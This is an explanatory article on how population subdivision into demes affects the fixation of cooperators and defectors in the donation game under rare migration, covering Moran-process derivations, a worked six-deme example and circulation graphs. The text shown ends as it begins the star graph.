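# Demes, graphs and the evolution of cooperation: fixation under rare migration

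## What are demes and fixation, and why does cooperation need explaining?

Cooperation is behaviour that helps others but puts the helper at some disadvantage, and evolutionary biologists and game theorists study how it can arise and spread. A standard example is the secretion of siderophores by many species of bacteria. These molecules bind scarce iron and make it available to nearby cells, so a cell that makes none can use those its neighbours produce. In *Resource heterogeneity and the evolution of public goods cooperation*, Stilwell, O'Brien and colleagues (2020) grew a siderophore-producing strain of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* alongside a non-producing one for 48 hours in rich, intermediate and poor media. The producers grew less well than the non-producers in all three. Yet microbes that make such shared goods are widespread. One possible explanation is population structure, meaning who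 lives next to whom and who competes with whom.

A *deme* is a local group in which everyone interacts and competes with everyone else. *Fixation* is the takeover of a deme, or of a whole population, by the descendants of one individual, and the *fixation probability* is the chance that this happens. Because real groups are finite, a type that reproduces slightly less well than its rivals can take over a small group by luck, and a better type can die out while it is still rare. Biologists call these chance effects genetic drift. The theory therefore mainly compares the chance that a lone cooperator's descendants take over a group of defectors with the chance that a lone defector's descendants take over a group of cooperators.

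### The donation game

Theorists often reduce the problem to the donation game, the simplest form of the prisoner's dilemma, which is played by two individuals. A cooperator bears a cost c to give its partner a benefit b, with b greater than c. A defector bears no cost and gives no benefit. The table shows the payoff to the individual in each row.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
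| **Cooperator** | b - c | -c |
| **Defector** | b | 0 |

In either column the defector earns c more than the cooperator, yet two cooperators earn b - c each and two defectors earn nothing. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* traces cooperation problems in general to this mismatch between individual incentives and collective goals. Other prisoner's dilemmas rank the payoffs in the same order, but in the donation game the gain from defecting is also the same against both kinds of partner, which makes the mathematics unusually simple.

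Now put N individuals in one group, k of them cooperators, and let everyone play with everyone else and earn the average payoff. Nobody plays against itself, so a cooperator has k - 1 cooperating partners out of N - 1, while a defector has k. The average payoffs are

cooperator: b(k - 1)/(N - 1) - c

defector: bk/(N - 1)

and the defector's lead is the difference between them,

payoff gap = c + b/(N - 1).

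Defectors out-earn cooperators in the same group by c + b/(N - 1), whether cooperators are rare or common. The first term is the cost of cooperating. The second arises because a cooperator's benefit goes to its rivals and never to itself, so a defector has one more cooperating partner than a cooperator does. Raising b therefore widens the gap inside the group. In a group of two, the whole benefit goes to the only competitor and the gap is c + b.

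With b = 3 and c = 1 in a group of four, the gap is 1 + 3/3 = 2:

| Cooperators in the group | Each cooperator earns | Each defector earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | -1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | none present |

Everyone's payoff rises with the number of cooperators. In a group of four, each member earns 2 if all cooperate and nothing if all defect. In any mixed group, though, each defector earns 2 more than each cooperator.

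In a very large group where everyone meets everyone, cooperation therefore declines. The standard model of such a population is the replicator equation, under which a type's share grows when it earns more than average and shrinks when it earns less. For the donation game the equation reduces to dx/dt = -c x(1 - x), where x is the cooperators' share, so that share falls from any starting point between 0 and 1, whatever the size of b. An explanation of cooperation has to change some assumption of this model. Dividing the population into small groups makes chance matter more and lets the groups differ from one another.

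### Populations made of demes

The idea that subdivision matters to evolution goes back to the geneticist Sewall Wright, whose *Evolution in Mendelian Populations* (1931) set out what became known as the shifting balance theory. According to the Genetics Society of America's blog Genes to Genomes, Wright held that adaptive evolution works best in a large population divided into partly isolated groups. Drift is strong in the small groups, so they diverge, and a group that happens on a better combination of genes can then spread. R. A. Fisher, another founder of population genetics, disputed this for decades. Wright's argument was about combinations of genes, but the same two processes, chance within small groups and spread between them, are the ones that matter for cooperation in demes.

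The island model, also associated with Wright, is the most familiar model of a subdivided population. In the version in *Assessment of the Global Variance Effective Size of Subdivided Populations*, all demes have the same size and migration runs at the same rate between every pair. Stepping-stone models came later and let migrants reach only neighbouring demes. Marrec, Lamberti and Bitbol (2020), in *Toward a universal model for spatially structured populations*, treat both as special cases of a graph with a deme at each node and migration along the links.

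M is the number of demes and N is the number of individuals in each. The six-deme example has M = 6 and N = 4, so its population of 24 is small enough to work through by hand. Individuals play the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and only within their own deme. Once there is a rule for turning payoffs into births and deaths, everything that happens within a deme follows from the payoffs in the table above.

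### The Moran process

Patrick Moran proposed such a rule in 1958, and evolutionary game theorists later adapted it to games. One step of the Moran process in a deme of N individuals runs as follows.

1. Every individual earns its average payoff from the game, and the payoff sets its fitness.
2. One individual reproduces. The draw weights individuals by fitness, so one with twice the fitness is twice as likely to be the parent.
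3. One individual dies. Everyone is equally likely to die, the parent included.
4. The offspring, an exact copy of its parent, takes the empty place.

At each step, the deme keeps its size and the number of cooperators changes by at most one. Without mutation, the deme eventually becomes all cooperators or all defectors and then stays that way. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010) point out in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* that the steps can describe learning as well as births and deaths. In the learning version, a random individual reconsiders its strategy and imitates a "teacher" chosen in proportion to fitness.

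How strongly payoff affects fitness is a separate choice, which the parameter w, the intensity of selection, captures. One common convention is linear: fitness equals 1 - w + w × payoff. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, note a drawback, which is that fitness has to be positive while payoffs can be negative, as a lone cooperator's is here, so w cannot exceed some maximum. If fitness is instead exponential in payoff,

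fitness = exp(w × payoff),

then w can take any positive value. With w = 0 the game has no effect on reproduction. The six-deme example uses the exponential form with w = 0.1.

Suppose the deme holds k cooperators, each with fitness f_C, and N - k defectors, each with fitness f_D. To gain a cooperator, the deme needs a cooperator to reproduce and a defector to die. Call the chance of this p_k:

p_k = [k f_C / (k f_C + (N - k) f_D)] × (N - k)/N

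To lose a cooperator, it needs a defector to reproduce and a cooperator to die. Call the chance of that q_k:

q_k = [(N - k) f_D / (k f_C + (N - k) f_D)] × k/N

In the remaining cases, the parent and victim are of the same type and nothing changes. Dividing q_k by p_k gives f_D/f_C, so the odds of a step down against a step up equal the ratio of the two fitnesses, whatever the composition of the deme.

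### Deriving the fixation probability

Let phi_k be the chance that cooperators eventually take over a deme that now holds k of them. Two values are obvious: phi_0 = 0, because cooperators who have died out cannot return, and phi_N = 1. For the values in between, look one step ahead. After that step the deme holds k - 1, k or k + 1 cooperators, so

phi_k = q_k phi_(k-1) + (1 - p_k - q_k) phi_k + p_k phi_(k+1).

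The term phi_k cancels from both sides, and what remains rearranges to

phi_(k+1) - phi_k = (q_k/p_k) (phi_k - phi_(k-1)).

Each added cooperator raises the chance of takeover by some increment, and each increment is the previous one times q_k/p_k. The first increment is phi_1 - phi_0, which is phi_1 itself. The second is phi_1 times q_1/p_1, the third multiplies that by q_2/p_2, and so on. There are N increments and they add up to phi_N - phi_0 = 1. Solving for phi_1 gives the fixation probability of a single cooperator:

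rho_C = phi_1 = 1 / [1 + q_1/p_1 + (q_1/p_1)(q_2/p_2) + ... + (q_1/p_1)(q_2/p_2)...(q_(N-1)/p_(N-1))]

Traulsen and Hauert give this derivation for any process in which the count changes by at most one per step, so the formula does not depend on the details of the Moran process. If the two types have the same fitness, every ratio is 1, the bracket adds up to N and the fixation probability is 1/N.

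The donation game makes the sum easy. The payoff gap is the same at every composition, so under exponential fitness the ratio f_D/f_C is too:

r = exp(w[c + b/(N - 1)])

The bracket becomes the geometric series 1 + r + r² + ... + r^(N-1), and

rho_C = (r - 1)/(r^N - 1).

The defector's chance, rho_D, needs no new calculation. A lone defector among N - 1 cooperators takes over exactly when those cooperators fail to, which has probability 1 - phi_(N-1). That is the last of the N increments, and it equals rho_C × r^(N-1). So

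rho_D/rho_C = r^(N-1) = exp(w[c(N - 1) + b]).

Moawad, Abbara and Bitbol (2023), in *Evolution of cooperation in deme-structured populations on graphs*, use these same expressions for takeover within a deme. They point out that a cooperator in a well-mixed deme has exactly the same fixation probability as a harmful mutant whose relative fitness stays at exp(-w[c + b/(N - 1)]) however many of its kind there are.

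### Cooperators and defectors in one deme

In the six-deme example, the payoff gap of 2 and w = 0.1 give r = exp(0.2), or about 1.221. A lone cooperator in a deme of four has payoff -1 and fitness 0.905, and each of the three defectors has payoff 1 and fitness 1.105. In the next step the cooperators gain a member with probability 0.161 and die out with probability 0.196. Nothing changes the rest of the time. The four increments are 0.181, 0.221, 0.270 and 0.329, so the cooperators' chance of taking over climbs from 0.181 with one cooperator to 0.401 with two and 0.671 with three. The first increment is rho_C and the last is rho_D:

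rho_C ≈ 0.181, rho_D ≈ 0.329, against a neutral 0.25.

The defector is exp(0.6) ≈ 1.82 times as likely to take over as the cooperator. Nearly one lone cooperator in five still ends up with a deme of its own descendants, despite a disadvantage at every step, because chance has a large effect in a group of four.

When selection is weak, meaning that w is small enough for only first-order effects to count, the formulas simplify to

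rho_C ≈ (1/N)(1 - (w/2)[b + c(N - 1)])

rho_D ≈ (1/N)(1 + (w/2)[b + c(N - 1)]).

These approximations hold when w and Nw are both much less than 1, in which case the linear and exponential conventions for fitness agree. In them, the defector's fixation probability is above 1/N by the same amount that the cooperator's is below it. In the example, they give 0.175 for the cooperator and 0.325 for the defector, close to the exact values even though Nw is 0.4.

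Deme size matters a good deal. The next table varies only N, keeping b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.1. Its last row shows the whole population of 24 as a single deme.

| N | Payoff gap | Neutral 1/N | rho_C | rho_D | rho_D/rho_C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.500 | 0.401 | 0.599 | 1.49 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.250 | 0.181 | 0.329 | 1.82 |
| 10 | 1.33 | 0.100 | 0.051 | 0.170 | 3.32 |
| 24 | 1.13 | 0.042 | 0.0085 | 0.114 | 13.5 |

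The payoff gap is widest in the smallest group, where the cooperator's gift goes to the fewest rivals. Even so, cooperators come closest to the neutral chance there, with 80 percent of it in a group of two and only 20 percent in a group of 24. Taking over a larger group requires more steps, each biased against the cooperator, and the accumulated bias, c(N - 1) + b, grows with N although the gap per step shrinks. Small demes therefore weaken selection against cooperators but do not reverse it. Because r is above 1 for any N and any positive b and c, a lone cooperator in a well-mixed deme always has less than the neutral chance and a lone defector always has more.

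The formulas assume that a deme's size never changes. Moawad and colleagues also simulated populations of demes whose sizes fluctuated around 18, with b = 2 and c = 1, and the results differed slightly from the theory. The agreement became excellent when they replaced the fixed-size values of rho_C and rho_D with values from simulations of a single fluctuating deme, so the error comes from the within-deme approximation.

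### Two tests of success

A cooperator's fixation probability means little without a comparison. *Two timescales in stochastic evolutionary games* (Lessard, 2024) discusses the two comparisons the field relies on.

Under the *neutral test*, cooperators succeed if a single cooperator in a population of defectors has a better chance of taking over than a neutral mutant, which has no advantage or disadvantage. A neutral mutant's chance is 1/N in one deme and 1/(MN) in a population of M demes, or 1/24 ≈ 0.042 in the six-deme example. This chance does not depend on how the demes connect, as long as no part of the population is cut off from the rest and the mutant is equally likely to appear anywhere. When all types are equal, the whole population eventually descends from one of the current MN individuals. Their chances of being that ancestor add up to 1, so the average chance, which is also the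 chance for a mutant placed at random, is 1/(MN).

Cooperators pass the *head-to-head test* if a single cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than a single defector is to take over a population of cooperators. If mutations are rare and equally likely in both directions, the population is nearly always all one type and occasionally switches, and in the long run it spends more time as the type that passes the test. In an isolated deme of four with the example's payoffs, cooperators fail the test, because a single cooperator takes over with probability 0.181 and a single defector with probability 0.329. The deme would still be all cooperators about 35 percent of the time, since 0.181/(0.181 + 0.329) ≈ 0.35.

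In a single deme playing the donation game the two tests agree, because rho_C < 1/N < rho_D, but they can disagree in other games. Traulsen and Hauert analyse coordination games, in which each type does better against its own kind, so a type gains ground only once its share passes some threshold. In a large population under weak selection, a type passes the neutral test if its threshold is below one third and the head-to-head test if it is below one half. With a threshold of 0.4, a type passes the head-to-head test even though a lone mutant of either type is less likely to fix than a neutral one. A claim that some population structure "favours cooperation" is therefore incomplete without specifying the test.

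### Soft and hard selection

Since cooperators fail both tests inside every deme, any advantage for them has to come from what happens between demes. That depends partly on whether a deme's success affects how many migrants it sends out. Under soft selection, every deme contributes equally to the migrants, whatever its members' fitness. Under hard selection, more productive demes contribute more, and in Lessard's definition the contribution is proportional to the deme's average fitness. In the six-deme example, members of an all-cooperator deme have fitness exp(0.2) ≈ 1.22 and members of an all-defector deme have fitness 1, so under Lessard's definition the cooperators' deme would send out 22 percent more migrants than the defectors' deme.

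## How does a mutant spread from one deme to the whole population?

A mutant's descendants can spread to other demes only by migrating. This process is easiest to analyse when migration is so rare that each deme becomes all one type before the next migrant arrives. The descendants must then take over the deme where the mutant arose, followed by the other demes one at a time. The probability that they take over the whole population is the product of the probabilities of these two stages.

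### Why only whole demes matter

Suppose a cooperator migrates into a deme of defectors and replaces one of them. It is a lone mutant in a well-mixed group, so its descendants take over the deme with probability rho_C and otherwise die out. If the next migrant arrives only after one type has taken over, it enters a uniform deme. Likewise, a defector that migrates into a deme of cooperators takes it over with probability rho_D. A migrant that joins a deme of its own type changes nothing.

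Whenever a migrant sets out, each deme is either all cooperators or all defectors, so a list of which demes are which describes the population completely. In the six-deme example, where each deme can hold 0 to 4 cooperators, this reduces the number of possible compositions from 5^6 = 15,625 to 2^6 = 64. Symmetry can shorten the description further. If every deme sends migrants to every other at the same rate, only the number of all-cooperator demes matters, and it has seven possible values. If the demes lie in a line and migrants move only to the next deme, cooperators who start from one deme always hold an unbroken run of demes, so the positions of the run's two ends are enough. *Impact of complex spatial population structure on early and long-term adaptation* (2024) uses this description for lines in which migration to the right and to the left can differ.

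Marrec and colleagues treat the changing list of which type occupies each deme as a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present state. Each step is one migration and the contest that follows it. Demes are mixed only during these contests, so the chain does not track mixed demes. As Moawad and colleagues point out, the payoffs of the game then affect the outcome only through the two within-deme fixation probabilities, rho_C and rho_D.

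The description also assumes that either the mutants or the residents die out before another mutation arises. This is the "rare mutation limit" of *Eco-evolutionary dynamics in finite network-structured populations with migration* (2023). The theory therefore requires contests within a deme to be much faster than migration, and migration to be much faster than mutation.

### The product of two probabilities

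Let one cooperator appear in a population of defectors. Its descendants take over their own deme with probability rho_C. Phi_C is the chance that a type holding exactly one whole deme goes on to take over all M demes. So

chance that one cooperator takes over the population = rho_C × Phi_C.

The probabilities multiply because the second stage does not depend on how cooperators took over the first deme. When migration is rare, no cooperator leaves that deme while the contest there is undecided, so if the cooperators die out, they are gone from the whole population. No outside defector enters during the contest either, so the formula for an isolated deme applies.

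Where demes differ in size or in their links, both probabilities depend on where the mutant arises, and the overall chance is an average over the starting demes. Marrec and colleagues use this average to confirm the neutral benchmark for demes of unequal size. The chance that a mutant arises in a given deme is proportional to the deme's size, but a neutral mutant's chance of taking over that deme is inversely proportional to it. The two effects cancel, so the neutral fixation probability is still 1 divided by the total number of individuals.

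### Solving for Phi

A population has M equal demes, each of which divides its migrants evenly among the others. Of these demes, i contain only cooperators. An all-cooperator deme places migrants in other demes at rate mu_C, and an all-defector deme does so at rate mu_D.

For the number of cooperator demes to rise by one, the migrant has to come from a cooperator deme, land in a defector deme and take it over. Call the probability of this P_i:

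P_i = [mu_C i / (mu_C i + mu_D (M - i))] × [(M - i)/(M - 1)] × rho_C

The first bracket is the chance that the migrant comes from a cooperator deme. The second is the chance that it lands in a defector deme, since M - i of the M - 1 possible destinations are of that type. For the number to fall by one, a defector has to migrate to a cooperator deme and take it over. This has probability

Q_i = [mu_D (M - i) / (mu_C i + mu_D (M - i))] × [i/(M - 1)] × rho_D.

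Let Phi_i be the chance that cooperators who now hold i demes eventually hold them all. Then Phi_0 = 0, Phi_M = 1, and looking one migration event ahead gives

Phi_i = Q_i Phi_(i-1) + (1 - P_i - Q_i) Phi_i + P_i Phi_(i+1).

This is the recurrence for a single deme with demes in place of individuals. As before, Phi_i cancels from both sides, and each increment of Phi equals the previous one times Q_i/P_i. That ratio of backward to forward steps is

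g = Q_i/P_i = (mu_D rho_D)/(mu_C rho_C).

It is the same for every i, so the M increments again form a geometric series that adds up to 1. Solving for the first gives

Phi_C = Phi_1 = (1 - g)/(1 - g^M),

and, for cooperators who start with i demes, Phi_i = (1 - g^i)/(1 - g^M). If g = 1 the increments are equal and Phi_C is 1/M.

The formula has the same form as the fixation probability within a deme, with M in place of N and g in place of r. Marrec and colleagues therefore describe a fully linked set of demes as a coarse-grained well-mixed population in which each deme takes the place of an individual. Within a deme, r compares two individuals over a single birth and death. When the sending rates are equal, g = rho_D/rho_C = r^(N-1), which is larger than r because it compounds the disadvantage over an entire contest for a deme.

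### Why the migration rate cancels

If all migration becomes ten times as frequent but stays within the rare-migration regime, mu_C and mu_D both rise tenfold, so the chance that the next migrant is a cooperator does not change. Migration events happen sooner, but the probabilities of their outcomes stay the same. The composition of the population also cancels from the ratio of P_i to Q_i, since both contain the factor i(M - i). They share this factor because every route from a cooperator deme to a defector deme has a matching route back.

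g depends on the ratio mu_D/mu_C, so it changes if one type of deme sends out more migrants than the other. A small difference arises in the model of Marrec and colleagues, where each individual migrates at a fixed rate and a deme's size settles at K(1 - death rate/birth rate), with K the carrying capacity. With K = 100 and a death rate of 0.1, a deme of residents with birth rate 1 holds 90 individuals on average, while a deme of mutants with birth rate 1.01 holds 90.1 and so sends out about 0.1 percent more migrants. In the calculations that follow, mu_D = mu_C, which corresponds to soft selection.

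### Six demes of four

In the six-deme example, rho_C is 0.181 and rho_D is 0.329, so g = exp(0.6) ≈ 1.82. Suppose cooperators hold one deme. The next migrant comes from that deme with probability 1/6, and its descendants then take over the destination deme with probability 0.181, so cooperators gain a second deme with probability 0.030. They lose their only deme with probability 0.055. The remaining 91.5 percent of migration events change nothing, either because the migrant joins its own type or because its descendants die out. When a change occurs, it favors defectors 65 percent of the time, however many demes each type holds.

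| All-cooperator demes | Chance of taking all six | Neutral chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.065 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.142 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.282 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 0.536 | 0.833 |

Even with half the demes, cooperators win the population only about one time in seven. For a single cooperator the two stages together give

0.181 × 0.023 = 0.0042,

against a neutral 1/24 ≈ 0.0417. The cooperator has a tenth of the neutral chance. Most of the loss comes in the second stage. Taking the first deme costs the cooperator about 28 percent of its neutral chance there, whereas Phi_C is only 14 percent of the neutral 1/6, because the cooperators have to win five more demes with the odds against them each time.

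For a single defector among cooperators, the same formulas apply with g replaced by 1/g. Its chance of spreading from one deme to all six is 0.464, and its overall chance of fixation is 0.329 × 0.464 ≈ 0.153, about 37 times the cooperator's. With equal sending rates, the ratio of the two overall probabilities is always g^M, which here is exp(3.6).

If the same 24 individuals formed a single well-mixed group, a cooperator's chance of fixation would be 0.0085, about twice as high as in the subdivided population. Subdivision lowers the chance here mainly because the defectors' payoff advantage is 2 in a deme of four but only 1.13 in a group of 24.

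The balance between the two stages is different for a beneficial mutant. Marrec and colleagues consider a mutant with a small constant advantage s in demes large enough that Ns is well above 1. Once such a mutant has taken over one deme, its chance of taking over the rest is about 1 - exp(-Ns). With N = 1000 and s = 0.01, that is 0.99995, so nearly all the risk of extinction lies in the first deme, and most of it in the first few generations. For a mutant with a disadvantage of the same size, the chance of completing the second stage is about exp(-Ns(M - 1)), which shrinks exponentially with the number of demes, M.

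### Checking the formula by simulation

The formula for Phi assumes that demes are always uniform when a migrant arrives. Marrec and colleagues tested it with simulations that did not build in this assumption, using five fully linked demes with a carrying capacity of 100 and a migration rate of one in a million. Each run started with one deme already full of mutants, so it tested only the second stage. The share of runs in which the mutants took over agreed very well with the formula across a range of mutant fitnesses.

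Moawad and colleagues tested the whole product for cooperators by simulating five demes in a ring, for which the formula for Phi is the same as for fully linked demes. Individuals could give birth, die or migrate at any time. A carrying capacity of 20 and a death rate of 0.1 gave each deme a steady size of 18, and the game had b = 2 and c = 1. Migration rates were between 1 and 4 per 100,000. They ran a million simulations for each setting, each starting with a single cooperator.

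Cooperators won a share of runs close to rho_C × Phi_C across the range of selection strengths. This share did not change when migration was four times as frequent in one direction around the ring as in the other. The small gap between simulation and prediction, already traced to fluctuating deme sizes, closed when simulated values of rho_C and rho_D replaced the fixed-size ones. Because only these within-deme values had changed, the test supports the other part of the theory, which treats the population as a list of uniform demes instead of tracking mixed ones.

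### How rare is rare?

In the rare-migration regime, a contest within a deme has to end before the next migrant arrives. Abbara and Bitbol (2023), in *Frequent asymmetric migrations suppress natural selection in spatially structured populations*, quantify this condition for a model based on a common type of laboratory experiment. Each deme grows for a fixed time from a small founding population, called the bottleneck, and a random sample of the grown population founds the next round. Some of the sampled individuals go to other demes. Let N be the bottleneck size, m the probability of migrating along a particular link at each round, and t the average number of rounds that a successful mutant needs to take over a deme.

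Each round, Nm individuals on average travel along the link. Over the duration of a takeover the expected number is Nmt, and the regime requires that this be far below one:

N m t << 1, or m << 1/(N t).

Abbara and Bitbol work through the case N = 1000 with an effective advantage of 0.01 per round. Such a mutant takes over a deme in about 700 rounds, so 1/(Nt) is about 1.4 per million, and they place the rare-migration regime at migration probabilities of about one in a million or less. One in a million is at the upper edge of this regime, because Nmt is then 0.7 and the chance that at least one migrant crosses a given link during a takeover is about one half. At one in a hundred million, that chance is less than one percent. The inequality also applies to each link separately, and a deme with four neighbours receives migrants from all of them.

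The inequality marks where the derivation is secure, but the formula can remain a good approximation at somewhat higher migration rates, because a single migrant that arrives during a contest is one individual in a thousand and barely changes the odds.

Migration can be far more frequent in small demes and still count as rare. In a Moran deme of N individuals, a neutral mutant that reaches fixation takes N(N - 1) steps on average, or N - 1 generations of N steps each. In a deme of four that is three generations, so one incoming migrant every few dozen generations would be fairly rare. Larger demes have more potential migrants and fixation takes longer, so for neutral mutants the highest migration rate per individual that still counts as rare is roughly proportional to 1/N².

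Theorists also define the regime as a limit instead of an inequality. *The propagation of a cultural or biological trait by neutral genetic drift* traces the ancestry of a deme's members backwards in time, as their lines of descent coalesce, or merge, into a single ancestor. In its "extreme slow migration limit", the probability that any line leaves the deme before all of them have merged goes to zero as m does, even for infinitely large populations. This is the same condition viewed backwards in time, because one line has taken over a deme when all its members descend from one recent local ancestor.

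For the fixation probability, m can be arbitrarily small as long as it is not zero, but other questions can require a minimum rate. Bitbol and Schwab (2013), in *Quantifying the role of population subdivision in evolution on rugged fitness landscapes*, studied pairs of mutations that are beneficial together although the first alone is neutral or harmful. Subdivision can help a population acquire such a pair sooner, because a harmful first mutation takes over a small deme more easily than a large population. But migration has to be rare enough for the demes to evolve almost independently and frequent enough for the beneficial pair to spread soon after one deme has acquired it. They calculated a range of migration rates that meets both conditions.

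### From Maruyama's result to a general theorem

The formulas above had predecessors in population genetics. In the 1970s Takeo Maruyama showed that subdivision leaves a mutant's fixation probability unchanged if migration is symmetric enough to preserve the overall share of mutants in the population, which geneticists call conservative migration. *The propagation of a cultural or biological trait by neutral genetic drift* credits this result, for both neutral and advantageous mutants, to Maruyama and Montgomery Slatkin.

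Slatkin's 1981 paper covered the two extremes of migration. In the high-migration limit, migrants mix the demes faster than chance makes them differ, and the population behaves as a single unit. In the low-migration limit, each deme comes to contain only one type before another migrant arrives, and the population evolves as types take over whole demes. The product rho_C × Phi_C applies in the low-migration limit.

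At first sight it seems to conflict with Maruyama's result, because the product for one-way migrants is not quite the fixation probability of a well-mixed population of MN individuals. Marrec and colleagues show where the difference comes from. In their main model a migrant arrives without anyone leaving in return. They also considered a version in which two demes of equal size exchange one individual each. A swap between a cooperator deme and a defector deme starts two contests at once, and the number of cooperator demes rises only if the cooperator takes over its new deme and the defector fails in the other. The ratio of backward to forward steps becomes

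g = [rho_D (1 - rho_C)] / [rho_C (1 - rho_D)].

When the two types have a constant fitness ratio r, substituting the single-deme formulas reduces this to r^N. The two stages then fit together exactly:

[(1 - r)/(1 - r^N)] × [(1 - r^N)/(1 - r^(MN))] = (1 - r)/(1 - r^(MN)).

The right-hand side is the fixation probability in one well-mixed Moran population of MN individuals, as Maruyama's result requires. With one-way migrants, g is r^(N-1) instead of r^N, so selection is slightly weaker. The difference is negligible when demes are large, but not when they hold four individuals. In the six-deme example, swaps would cut a single cooperator's chance of fixation from 0.0042 to 0.0018. A well-mixed population of 24 would also give 0.0018 if defectors had a constant lead of 2. If those 24 individuals play the donation game together, the lead is only 1.13 and the chance is 0.0085. Maruyama's equality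 applies to mutants of fixed fitness, whereas dividing a population that plays a game can change the payoffs.

The equality also requires stable demes. Barton (1993), in *The probability of fixation of a favoured allele in a subdivided population*, confirmed that under symmetric migration the fixation probability of a favoured allele does not depend on population structure. He also showed that random extinction of demes lowers this probability, because it adds another source of randomness.

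Marrec and colleagues extended the low-migration approach to arbitrary links between demes. In their model, birth, death and migration are independent events, so a migration can happen without a birth or death triggering it. Many earlier models with a graph of individuals or demes combined these events in a fixed order, and their results depended on that order. Under rare migration, the only inputs to Marrec and colleagues' model are the deme sizes, the migration rates and the two within-deme probabilities.

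### Proving that the simplification is valid

The argument so far takes for granted that fast contests and slow migration can be treated one after the other. Lessard derives this as a limit by using two timescales. His demes have a fixed, finite size and update in discrete steps, with all individuals replaced at each step. He writes the table of transition probabilities for the whole population, including all its mixed states, as

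S = U + mV.

Here U describes one step in demes with no migration at all, and mV is the correction for migration, with V settling to a fixed table as m becomes small. He then applies a lemma that Martin Möhle proved in 1998. Measure time in units of 1/m steps, so that a typical migration event takes about one unit however small m is. As m goes to zero, the probabilities of moving between states over a time t approach

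P exp(t P V P),

where P gives the eventual result of letting isolated demes run until each is uniform. The first P means that any mixed deme in the starting population settles at once on the new clock. The exponential describes a Markov chain on lists of uniform demes. Each jump in it consists of a migration event, V, followed by another immediate settling, P. This is the same chain as the one behind the recurrence for Phi, now obtained as a limit of the full process.

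In Slatkin's low-migration limit, the demes also become infinitely large. Lessard keeps the size and number of demes fixed and lets only the migration rate go to zero, so the limit exists even for demes of four individuals. He needs large demes only for some further approximations to the within-deme probabilities.

Lessard's version also allows payoffs to differ between demes. For large demes, weak selection and migrants that spread evenly, he finds that a type holding one deme has more than the neutral chance 1/M of taking over the population if it is risk-dominant in the payoffs averaged over all demes. A type is risk-dominant if it earns more than its rival against a partner who is equally likely to be of either type. In the donation game, cooperators earn c less than defectors against either type of partner, so they fail this condition whatever the benefits and costs in each deme.

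*Mutant Fixation for a Stochastic Evolutionary Model in Fragmented Populations* (Fu and Komarova, 2026) gives the most general version so far. The demes can have different sizes and their own birth and death processes, and migration can be stronger in one direction than the other. The links can form any strongly connected network, meaning that migrants can eventually get from any deme to any other by following links in their permitted directions. This condition matters because a mutant that arose elsewhere cannot enter a deme that never receives migrants, so it cannot take over the whole population, however great its advantage.

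Fu and Komarova's reduction theorem establishes that, as migration becomes very slow, the fixation probabilities of the full process approach those of a chain on lists of all-mutant and all-resident demes. The same holds for absorption times, which are the times until the whole population is of one type. With unequal demes, the chain has to record which demes are mutant, because their number alone no longer determines the probabilities of the next step. Six unequal demes give 62 lists that contain both types, so finding their fixation probabilities means solving 62 linear equations. The fixation probability of a single mutant is again the probability that it takes over its own deme times the probability that mutants then spread from that deme to the whole population, averaged over the demes where it might arise. Fu and Komarova also derive explicit formulas for the fixation probability and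 fixation time of a single mutant.

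## Does the pattern of links between demes change the outcome?

In the six-deme example, every deme sends migrants to every other at the same rate. Links are often less even, because migrants may reach only neighbouring demes or one deme may supply many others. If every deme receives as many migrants as it sends out, cooperators do exactly as well as on fully linked demes, whatever the pattern of links. If inflow and outflow differ, cooperators can do better or worse, but their chance of fixation, averaged over all starting demes, stays below the neutral benchmark as long as migration rates do not depend on who lives in a deme.

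### Why balanced links make no difference

Let m_ij be the rate at which each individual in deme i migrates to deme j, with N individuals in every deme. The links form a *circulation graph* if, for every deme, the total migration rate in equals the total migration rate out. Marrec and colleagues proved that every circulation graph has the same Phi as fully linked demes. The proof works with any set S of demes that cooperators currently hold.

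1. Cooperators gain a deme when a migrant leaves S and its descendants take over the destination. This happens at rate N × rho_C × Out, where Out is the sum of the rates on all links that lead out of S.
2. Cooperators lose a deme when a defector enters S and its descendants take over. This happens at rate N × rho_D × In, where In is the sum of the rates on all links that lead into S.
3. The ratio of losses to gains is therefore g × In/Out, where g = rho_D/rho_C as before.
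4. In a circulation graph, each deme's inflow equals its outflow, so the inflows of all demes in S add up to the same total as their outflows. Both totals include the links that run from one deme in S to another. Removing those links from both totals leaves In = Out.
5. The ratio of losses to gains is therefore g for every possible S. The number of cooperator demes goes up or down with the same odds as on fully linked demes, so Phi_i = (1 - g^i)/(1 - g^M).

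Conversely, a graph that matches fully linked demes from every starting point must be a circulation. If cooperators hold a single deme, then by step 3 their odds of losing it before they gain another are g only if that deme's inflow equals its outflow.

In a ring where migrants move clockwise at one rate and anticlockwise at another, each deme sends and receives the sum of the two rates, so the ring is a circulation even if all migration is one-way. A *periodic lattice*, a grid whose edges wrap around so that every deme has four neighbours, is also a circulation, even if the rates differ between the four directions. If the rate from i to j always equals the rate from j to i, any connected network is a circulation, even if some demes have more links than others. In a line, for example, the end demes receive less than the others but also send less. With the payoffs of the six-deme example,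 a cooperator deme on any of these graphs takes over all six with probability 0.023.

Moawad and colleagues simulated a lattice of nine demes with the same deme size and payoffs as in their five-deme ring. The share of runs in which cooperators took over again agreed well with the formula and did not depend on how migration rates differed between directions.

Erez Lieberman, Christoph Hauert and Martin Nowak proved the theorem in 2005 for graphs with one individual at each node. In *Evolutionary graph theory revisited* (2015), Pattni, Broom and colleagues worked out which of these graphs match a well-mixed population under six rules for births and deaths. When the rule draws a link with probability proportional to its weight times the fitness of the individual at its start, a graph matches if and only if it is a circulation. The deme model has this form, with the migration rate as the weight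 and the takeover probability in place of fitness.

### The star

A star has one central deme linked to M - 1 outer demes, called leaves, which have no links with one another. Each individual in a leaf migrates to the centre at rate m_I, and each individual in the centre migrates to any given leaf at rate m_O. The ratio

α = m_I/m_O

measures the asymmetry. At α = 1 the star is a circulation. Below 1, the centre sends out more migrants than it receives, and above 1 it receives more than it sends.

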